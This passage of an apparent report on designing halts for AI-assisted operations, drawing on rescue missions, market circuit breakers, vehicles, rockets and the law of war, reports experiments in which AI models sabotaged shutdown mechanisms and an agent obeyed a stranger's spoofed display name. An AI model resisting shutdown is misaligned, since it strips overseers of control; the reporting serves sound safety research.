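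The review group accepted six helicopters as a firm minimum but thought that starting with eight left too little margin. It judged that a planner free of other constraints would have started with at least ten. It also found that other conditions for aborting were too vague. The planners had meant to abort if the crews met weather they could not safely fly through by sight, but nobody had defined or tested the minimum visibility. When the flight leader met the dust, he landed and radioed the task force commander that he thought he could continue, and the commander told him to do so. The helicopters arrived 50 to 85 minutes late, which could have ended the mission by itself because too little darkness remained.

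The group would have set firm limits for weather and lateness, and would have had the flight leader turn everyone back if too few aircraft remained. It acknowledged that very strict criteria could have discouraged initiative. But aborting early because of the dust might have allowed another attempt on a later night.

The blade warning was also a trigger, and perhaps a poor one. It indicated that a blade might have lost its internal nitrogen, which could result from a crack or just a leaky valve or seal. Other helicopters in the same family had suffered 31 cracks, three of which led to crashes. This model had flown more than 38,000 hours without a crack, and all 43 blades that crews had sent in after such warnings were sound. The manufacturer had calculated that even a cracked blade would last for hours at moderate speeds, and the Air Force allowed up to five more hours of flight after a warning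 at 130 knots or less. That would probably have been enough to reach Desert One. The group concluded that the crew could have made a better-informed decision if someone had researched the warning and told them the findings.

The crew may still have been right to stop, because finding 43 sound blades out of 43 is consistent with a true risk of up to about 7 per cent per warning. If a crash is far worse than losing one helicopter, a 7 per cent risk is well above the threshold for stopping. But losing this helicopter also brought the mission closer to its minimum number of helicopters, and a crew that did not know the risk could not weigh it against the harm to the mission.

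Secrecy had a similar effect on the pilot who turned back in the dust. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and did not know that the weather at Desert One was good. The crew of the lead transport aircraft knew, but nobody told him, because the force was keeping radio silence. He later said that he would probably have continued had he known, which would have put six working helicopters at the site. The planners had also kept the weather forecasters and the pilots in separate security compartments. The plan's weather annex included a table showing how often such dust occurred, yet the dust surprised the pilots.

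For the same reason, the planners decided against an independent expert review and largely reviewed the plan themselves. The group called secrecy its most controversial issue. It was reluctant to criticise precautions that had kept the mission secret, and the hostages' survival depended on surprise. But it concluded that most of its suggested changes would not have endangered that secrecy, and it recommended "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". It also agreed unanimously that no single change would have guaranteed success. The case gives drafters a reason to tell people at least the parts of a trigger that depend on them. A pilot deciding whether to turn back needs to know that the mission requires six helicopters and how many are left.

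### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock markets halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by a published percentage from its previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, a fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) closes the markets for the rest of the day. These market-wide halts are separate from the kill functions that shut down a single firm's trading software.

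According to a rule filing published by the SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. Repeated checks of a market hovering around a 7 per cent loss therefore cannot set off one pause after another.

The thresholds took several attempts to get right. The markets introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost almost 23 per cent in a day. By 1998 trading stopped for 30 minutes if the Dow fell 350 points, which by then was only about 4 per cent. Critics feared that such early halts could cause panic selling instead of calming it, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported. Regulators raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, so that markets would shut only in "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions".

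Those thresholds turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices plunged and recovered within minutes without setting off a market-wide halt. The SEC then approved the current percentages and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark. The circuit breakers halted trading on 9 March 2020 for the first time since 1997, as Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* recounts, and did so again three days later.

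Market regulators can test a halt threshold against decades of daily prices, and critics can see every halt and argue about whether it helped. Few secret operations have these advantages, and a task force may run an operation only once. Its drafters can still copy the market rules by setting the threshold as a percentage, which does not become outdated as the scale of the operation changes, and by limiting repeated halts.

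### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will take further precautions. Measuring whether an AI has reached a threshold is harder than counting helicopters or checking a share price. The thresholds also differ in how firmly they oblige anyone to stop.

Anthropic's framework once had something close to a halting trigger. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful set the pace and the world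 may be less safe. But a promise gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it as a model approaches the threshold. In 2024, while the promise was still in place, Anthropic had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance to decide whether a model was near a threshold, because such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", which could lead to a missed halt or a false one.

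Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company's models would meet it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They would also meet it if progress in AI capabilities doubled, automated research plausibly accounted for much of the doubling, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If a normal year's advances were equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a doubled year's would be equivalent to 81 times (9 × 9). The baseline is the rate of progress without significant help from AI, which nobody can now observe directly. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

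The second route applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, and in November the company relied on what it expected. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its securities filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

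There is a good argument for letting a threshold count expected progress, because one that required proof would often be triggered too late. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished. In its filing, Anthropic describes much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators" and admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

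But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

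METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to settle whether progress has passed a threshold of two. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are not much better placed to judge, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate.

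Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, pursuing ambitious security research and publishing reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon match those models can already make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The policy has the observation and threshold of a halting trigger, but the action it requires is mostly something other than a halt, and Anthropic makes the observation itself.

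A drafter can still use expectations by tying them to an event others can verify. The fourth failure in the strait, a model update that hides ships carrying weapons, is an example. If the trigger relied on results, shipments might get through for weeks before anyone noticed. The task force could instead treat any update notice from the supplier as the trigger, and keep the new version out of the operation until it has scored a set of past tracks correctly. Everyone on the board can check whether the version number has changed without having to predict how the model will behave.

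## Choosing what stops, how fast, and in what safe state

A trigger has to name an action, and switching the system off is often the wrong one. Perez gives the example of a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. On the night of 5 July 2013, its engineer parked it on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

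A safe state is the condition a system is left in after a halt, chosen so that stopping does not itself cause harm. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define the term. Drafters therefore have to decide which parts stop, how fast, and what keeps running.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers have a standard vocabulary for this. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which a robot maker's manual explains in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*:

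- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

For a flying drone, category 0 means falling, category 1 means landing before the motors stop, and category 2 means hovering.

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts working, but heavy machinery can keep moving after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric warns customers to keep people away while a machine coasts down. Category 1 uses the motors to brake, which helps only if the controls still work. Category 2 makes restarting easy, but it leaves the power on, so a faulty controller could set the machine moving again. The sensor maker wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger.

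Software has rough equivalents. An operator can kill a program mid-task, let it finish and then close it, or pause it with its memory and connections intact. Pausing preserves the most evidence, but a paused AI agent whose passwords still work can act again as soon as anyone resumes it.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, each with its own difficulty. On an escalator, the hazard is visible and stopping is usually safe, so the difficulty is getting people to press the button when they should and not otherwise. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing that caught in an escalator.

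Operators must shut down a process plant, such as a refinery, in a set order because it holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. An automatic system of sensors and valves backs them up, and engineers commonly design it so that losing power moves the plant towards its safe state. But attackers can target that system too. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

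Stopping a train also takes coordination, because a stopped train is a danger to the one behind it. A London rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then go on cautiously, and treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. People inside the train need information too. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled Underground carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it.

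AI agents offer at least six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms often control them, and a halt at one may leave work running at another. If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. Cutting the power does not recall a message or payment already sent, and it may destroy logs that investigators need.

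An agent may also work against the halt. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Those tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16 per cent in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a halt should rely on controls that the agent cannot alter and that check who sent the order.

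### Automated vehicles: the minimal risk condition

A driverless car on a busy road cannot simply cut its power. Its designers instead give it a "minimal risk condition". Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) takes the definition from SAE, an engineering standards body: a condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, sets out how a fully automated vehicle should get there:

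1. The vehicle detects a reason to stop. This may be a collision, a fault that prevents it from driving, or the limit of the conditions it was designed for, such as heavy snow. Passengers can also request a stop.
2. It warns its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights.
3. It slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless it has suffered a severe failure.
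4. It stays there until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

At that rate of braking, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 7 seconds and 96 metres to stop. The car must be able to steer and brake throughout that time, so the fallback cannot depend on the part that has failed.

National and international rules are still changing. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulations use the term "mitigated risk condition". One of the two, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force and will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs'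 *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. China's mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about where to stop. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a car with no human fallback should stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

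A car can meet such a definition and still stop somewhere dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the UN rules, points out that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe location, and that the regulation does not define one. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) notes that "minimal risk condition" can mean either the best state the automated system can still reach or the state it ought to reach given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the shoulder is clear but the driving software can only brake in its lane, stopping there satisfies the first meaning but not the second. Drafters of a trigger should write down the state they expect, because otherwise whatever state the system reaches will count as safe.

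The manoeuvre meant to bring a vehicle to a safe state can itself cause harm. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here the safe action was to stay still. A state that is safe for one car can also cause problems when many cars enter it at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars waited at junctions for remote confirmation and made the congestion worse.

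### Rockets: autonomous flight termination

A rocket that veers off course cannot stop in midair, so the safest option is to shut down its engines or destroy it while the pieces will still fall somewhere empty. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each flight and sent that command by radio if needed. Many rockets now carry a system that does this automatically. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with one in February 2017.

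Before launch, safety analysts work out where debris could fall and load rules into the system. The system has navigation sensors separate from those that steer the rocket. Many times a second, it calculates where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. One rule ends the flight if that point crosses a boundary. Another lets the rocket continue past a certain stage only if it has passed through a "gate" on its planned course. A third limits how long the rocket may fly without valid position data, based on how soon it could reach a populated area.

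For flights that could do the most harm, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires these systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate this by testing whole systems alone, engineers would need 2,995 successes in a row, because a system that was only 99.9 per cent reliable would have just under a 5 per cent chance of such a run. They instead test components and duplicate them. Two independent channels that each work 97 per cent of the time would both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time (0.03 × 0.03). Duplication does not help, however, if someone loads the same wrong boundary into both channels.

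In May 2017 safety officers ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing its data. The rocket was working normally, but a contractor had set up equipment on the ground incorrectly. An autonomous onboard system avoids that kind of false halt because it does not need a link to the ground, but it can still be slow to take effect. When SpaceX first launched its full Starship rocket in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket held together for roughly another 40 seconds.

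### Run-time assurance: handing over to a simpler controller

Flight termination ends the mission, whereas in run-time assurance a simple controller takes over from a complex one and keeps the machine safe. Engineers often cannot verify a complex controller, such as a neural network, for every situation, but they can verify the simple controller and the switch that brings it in. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement. One component checks the incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the aircraft is about to exceed them.

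The handover has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. If a drone is flying at speed *v* towards the edge of its permitted area, the handover takes time *t* and the recovery function brakes at rate *a*, the drone needs a distance of

**v × t + v²/(2a)**.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second handover and another 50 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor waited until the drone was 40 metres from the edge, it would detect the problem correctly but too late to keep the drone inside.

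Fighter aircraft already use a system of this kind. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up. It takes over only when waiting longer would mean hitting the ground, then rolls the wings level, climbs and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. The designers made it wait until the last moment because pilots would not trust a system that kept interrupting them.

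Run-time assurance needs a danger that instruments can measure and a simple action that is known to be safe. Instruments can measure height above the ground, but not whether a fishing crew is innocent. In the strait, a monitor could detect missing data or implausible scores, but no simple controller could work out the correct scores.

### When the link is lost

Drafters need a separate rule for lost communications, because the order to halt may be one of the messages that does not arrive. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, expects fast combat with degraded communications to increase the demand for autonomy. Armed forces may therefore want a system to keep working in the very conditions in which nobody can stop it. There are four basic choices:

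| On losing contact | Main benefit | Main risk in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The force keeps the machine and takes it away from people it might harm | An enemy with a jammer can end the mission at will, or follow the machine home |
| Hold position | The operator may regain contact | The machine uses up fuel and is an easy target |
| Deactivate | It cannot start a new attack | It may crash or fall into enemy hands, and a defensive weapon leaves people unprotected |
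| Continue | Jamming does not stop the mission | It acts on old information, and nobody can call it off if civilians arrive or a ceasefire begins |

Returning also depends on accurate navigation. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its communications and fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed there instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost contact near Washington, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace before its operators regained control.

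The choices can be combined. A surveillance drone might hold for two minutes and then return by a route that varies from flight to flight. An armed drone could do the same with its weapons locked. If a weapon must continue, its permission to attack should end after a fixed time or when it leaves a fixed area. The US directive on autonomous weapons already requires such limits. Deactivating a gun that protects a ship from missiles could be the most dangerous choice, so a commander might let it continue to fire at fast incoming objects but not at slow aircraft.

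### The time budget

A halt is useful only if it takes effect before the harm. The drafters should therefore add up the time needed to detect the problem, decide to halt, send the order and carry it out, and compare the total with the time available.

A missile-defence battery might have 90 seconds between first radar contact and impact, the kind of case that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about in 2026. The system takes 25 seconds to classify the object as a missile. The interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, so the battery must fire by the 60th second. That leaves 35 seconds to discover that the object is a friendly aircraft and hold fire. A contrasting case is an AI system that summarises intercepted messages for a weekly intelligence assessment and has begun to attribute statements to the wrong people. The times in the table are invented, but a drafter could replace them with measurements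 from exercises.

| Stage | Missile defence, officer decides | Missile defence, automatic hold | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 days |
| Decision | 15 seconds | Under 1 second | 4 hours |
| Transmission | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 hour |
| Execution | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 day |
| Total | 30 seconds | Under 16 seconds | 3 days 5 hours |
| Time available | 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 7 days |

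The officer has only five seconds to spare. If one decision in ten takes longer than 20 seconds, one halt in ten will come too late, so the time budget should be based on slow decisions, not average ones. If the officer must telephone a superior first, the halt cannot happen in time. A real crew faced a similar limit in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

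In the intelligence task, automating the decision would save only four hours out of 77, so there is little reason to take it away from people, who have time to disagree about the evidence. The analysts would gain more by checking the summaries every day instead of every two days, or by recording which reports used which summaries so they could withdraw the faulty ones faster.

Only an automatic trigger can work if people cannot complete the stages of a halt in time, if their order cannot reach the system, or if the system acts so often that nobody can examine each case. But the machine must be able to measure the condition for halting, and a false halt must be tolerable. In missile defence, a false halt could let a real missile through, so an automatic hold should cover only the track that matches a friendly aircraft's identification signal and leave the battery free to fire at others.

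If people are too slow and instruments cannot detect the failure, no trigger will work, and the operation has to change. Perez notes that a speed limit can ensure a train has enough time to brake, even though no rule can shorten the time it needs. He also suggests a compulsory delay before some actions become irreversible, such as holding a bank transfer before settlement. A commander could likewise require an hour between an AI system's recommendation and any strike on a fixed target.

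### Halting decision-support software in part

Software that only advises people has no machinery to stop, and many of its users may depend on functions that still work. A partial halt can withdraw only the faulty function. Perez describes how Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars over their Autosteer feature was a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. An intelligence agency could similarly withdraw an AI system's summaries but keep its translations, provided that the fault does not affect both.

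Another option is to stop new outputs but leave the old ones visible. This suits a fault that has just begun, such as one caused by a bad data feed, but the old outputs will go out of date. A map that stopped updating at noon can still look current at three. Each output needs an expiry time, and the screen should show that the system has stopped. If the fault may have begun earlier, the operators must also withdraw the old outputs and tell whoever received copies.

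Returning to manual work is the most complete of these halts and the hardest to do well. A staff that could examine 50 targets a day by hand would need 20 days to get through the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the campaign against Iran. A trigger that requires manual work should therefore also specify how much the operation must slow down. Otherwise, people will be tempted to approve targets they have barely examined.

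People may also have lost some of the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found their hand-flying rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks usually handled by automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Both studies suggest that operators should practise the judgement the AI normally supplies as well as the physical procedure.

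Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service without AI, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. A military staff could set itself a similar minimum and regularly test whether it can meet it with the AI switched off. If it cannot, the commander will have a strong reason to ignore the trigger when it fires.

### Safe states for the strait

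The task force and the review board agree that no halt will switch off the radar, the tracking or the logs. The task force can then still watch suspicious ships, and investigators will have the data they need. The four failures call for different halts:

1. **Smugglers deceive the secret sensor.** The task force suspends night boardings and removes the sensor's data from the scores. Patrol boats follow high-scoring ships at a distance until daylight. This reduces the commander's risk of losing a shipment, although a ship may reach port first.
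2. **Search results arrive late.** The system withholds the next list without waiting for a person to decide, because software can check whether a report is missing.
3. **The system swaps two tracks.** Once the duty officer has halted the list and the boardings, as already agreed, officers plot tracks by hand and confirm each ship's identity by sight before anyone boards it. They can handle only a few ships per shift, so they practise once a week.
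4. **A model update hides ships carrying weapons.** Nothing stops while the task force tests the new version, but the supplier must agree to keep the old one available.

Sailors may already be searching a ship when an order to cancel arrives. If they have moved the crew or stopped the engine, leaving at once could be unsafe, so they end the search, return the ship to its crew in working order and then leave. Similarly, when American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

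The nearest ship is 40 minutes away, and a boarding team on its way keeps radio silence for the last 15, which leaves 25 minutes to order it to stop. Reporting a mismatch takes up to 5 minutes, the duty officer has 10 minutes to act, the deputy has another 5, and sending the order takes 2. Together these steps can take up to 22 minutes, and one failed radio call could use up the remaining 3.

The board therefore adopts the old railway rule that silence means stop. Before the team begins its silent approach, the duty officer must confirm that the list is still valid, and if the team hears nothing, it turns back. A smuggler could use a jammer to prevent a boarding, so the commander accepts the rule only if a patrol boat follows any ship near which the radio fails. Once the silent approach begins, no order can reach the team for 15 minutes, so the sailors themselves also check the ship's number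 or photograph before they climb aboard.

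## Who may order a halt, and which halts the law already requires

The duty officer has ten minutes to act under the strait's time budget, which assumes the officer may stop a boarding without asking anyone. Someone has to grant that authority beforehand. Perez used about 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database to study what happens when an AI system causes harm. Two language models from rival laboratories coded each incident under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained.

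Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles and robots, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how often people fail to stop harmful AI, because a system halted early may never cause an incident worth reporting.

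### Five places to put the authority

Drafters can give the power to halt to anyone present, a named officer, two people jointly, an outside body or a machine.

Letting anyone stop the operation makes sense when the danger is visible and a false halt does little damage. The person nearest the harm often sees it first and may have no rank. But people may not know they are allowed to act, as the death on the escalator near Boston showed. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. That is only one case, but telling people about their authority takes little effort. When anyone may stop a machine, however, investigators may be unable to find out who did.

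A named officer can learn the trigger and practise responding to it, and everyone knows whom to call. But the officer may still hesitate. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots break off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although they have the authority to do so and the rules require it. The officer may also be far from the danger. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California addressed that problem with a rule that lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and guarantees the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

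Requiring two people to agree prevents one person from halting an operation by mistake or out of malice, but it also gives either of them a veto. Suppose that each of two officers would order a needed halt 90 per cent of the time and a false halt on 2 per cent of good days, and that they judge independently:

| Who can halt | Needed halts that happen | Good days with a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90 per cent | 2 per cent |
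| Either of two officers | 99 per cent | About 4 per cent |
| Both officers together | 81 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

If two officers judged independently, letting either one order a halt would cut missed halts from one in ten to one in a hundred, while requiring both to agree would raise them to nearly one in five. Officers who look at the same screen will not judge independently, so the real differences will be smaller. When either can act, each may also wait for the other, which is why the strait's rule names the duty officer first and brings in the deputy after ten minutes. Requiring both to agree is better suited to a halt that is itself dangerous or irreversible, such as switching off a ship's missile defences, if there is time to confer.

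An outside body has no mission to protect and can stop a commander who refuses to stop, but it is usually slower and knows less. Governments also differ in how freely they let such bodies act. As Perez explains, an American inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the workplace, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a federal court for an order. The American environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. A military review board could have either kind of power, but the power to seek a court order would be useless for a boarding 40 minutes away.

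Hesitation and career worries don't keep a machine from halting an operation, but it can do so only for reasons that someone has put into numbers. People should therefore keep their own power to halt alongside the machine's.

Most operations need more than one person or system that can order a halt. In the strait, any sailor on a boarding team can call off that team's boarding, the duty officer or deputy can suspend the whole list, and the software can withhold a list when search results are missing. The review board can also order a halt, but it will usually be the last to learn of a problem.

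### Checking that an order is genuine

A smuggler with a radio could tell a boarding team to turn back. The team needs a way to check who sent an order, and so does any AI agent that accepts one, as the agent that obeyed a stranger's false display name demonstrated. For orders between computers, engineers would normally use digital signatures:

1. Before the operation, each person with authority to halt receives a device holding a secret key. The receiving system stores a matching public key for each person and a list of what that person may stop.
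2. The order identifies the operation, the part to stop, the time and a serial number. The sender's device uses the secret key to compute a signature from that exact text.
3. The receiving system checks the signature against the public key. If anyone has altered a word, the check fails. The serial number prevents an enemy from recording a genuine order and sending it again later.
4. The receiving system acknowledges the order, and reports again when the halt is complete. A sender who hears nothing tries another channel.

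Over a voice radio, code words from a printed table can do the same job if nobody uses a word twice. Each person should have a separate key or table. If people share one, nobody can tell afterwards who gave the order, and a single theft compromises everyone.

Drafters also have to decide what to do when a halt order can't be verified, perhaps because the duty officer has lost the code table. They can use the same calculation as for setting thresholds. If a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one, an unverified order should be obeyed when the chance that it is genuine and justified is more than about 5 per cent. A boarding team should therefore wait at a distance while it checks. But a missile-defence crew should not stop defending on an unverified order, since a false halt could kill everyone it protects. An enemy who discovers that unverified orders work will send more of them, so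 the rule needs review after the first fake order.

A signature proves who sent an order without revealing why they sent it. The two briefed members of the strait's review board could order a halt because of something they know about the secret sensor, and the duty officer could obey without learning their reason. The officer would rely entirely on the members' authority and could not judge whether the halt was wise.

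### Why more people may stop than restart

Factory machines already have different rules for stopping and restarting. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a single action by one person must stop the machine. Releasing the button must not restart it, and someone must give a separate start command.

The rules for halting and restarting differ for three reasons. A sailor who sees the wrong number on a hull knows enough to stop a boarding, but not enough to confirm that the tracking system is working again. A mistaken stop can usually be corrected within hours, whereas a mistaken restart exposes people to the original danger. And a commander who could restart alone could in effect veto any halt by lifting it a minute later.

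Restrictions on restarting make people more reluctant to stop. An officer who expects a false alarm to delay the task force by a week will wait for more evidence than one who expects a delay of an hour. A quick restart procedure for obvious mistakes, such as a button pressed by accident, helps to keep these delays short without letting the commander overrule serious halts.

### The law of war: when a problem "becomes apparent"

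Some halts are already compulsory, whatever the drafters agree. The main one in war comes from Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Under article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that one of three things is true:

- The target is not a military objective.
- The target has special protection, as a hospital does.
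- The expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states without a treaty, lists a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

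The article does not specify who must act. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the duty to cover only people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that view, who has the legal duty depends partly on how a force distributes authority. If nobody near the attack may call it off, perhaps nobody near it is breaking the law by continuing. A trigger that names the person who must act avoids this problem.

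Software makes the words "becomes apparent" harder to apply. Suppose a targeting system gives a 95 per cent probability that a building is a barracks, and a commander approves a strike. Four minutes before impact, new images lower the figure to 40 per cent. The system stores the new figure, but the commander's screen still shows the building in green. It is hard to say whether it has "become apparent" that the target may be civilian.

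One answer is no, because something can become apparent only to a person. This is the more natural reading, and it avoids blaming a commander for a number no one could see. Its defenders can also argue that such systems hold many weak and contradictory signals, so attackers would constantly have to cancel sound attacks if every signal counted.

The opposing argument is that the duty falls on the attacking side as a whole, so what its machines detect counts as apparent to it. Otherwise a force could escape the duty by building screens that hide doubts. The same article requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets, and a force that leaves a warning unread on a server is arguably doing neither. The first reading also works badly for a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch. If nobody were watching, nothing could become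 apparent, and the duty would have no effect when it mattered most.

Treating the commander's guilt and the state's responsibility as separate questions would resolve part of the disagreement. Convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of what that person knew or intended. A state can breach the treaty because of how its forces organised their information, even if no individual is guilty. Britain's declaration takes a middle position, that commanders must decide on the information "reasonably available to them" at the time. It is still open to argument whether that includes a figure that the system had but did not show on the screen.

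Secrecy compartments cause the same problem without any software, since an analyst may know that a building is a school but be forbidden to tell the pilot. In both cases, drafters can avoid much of the legal dispute by specifying which changes must reach the person who can call off the attack, and how quickly. In the barracks example, the rule might turn the building red and withdraw the approval if the figure falls below 80 per cent.

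### Directive 3000.09: terminate or ask

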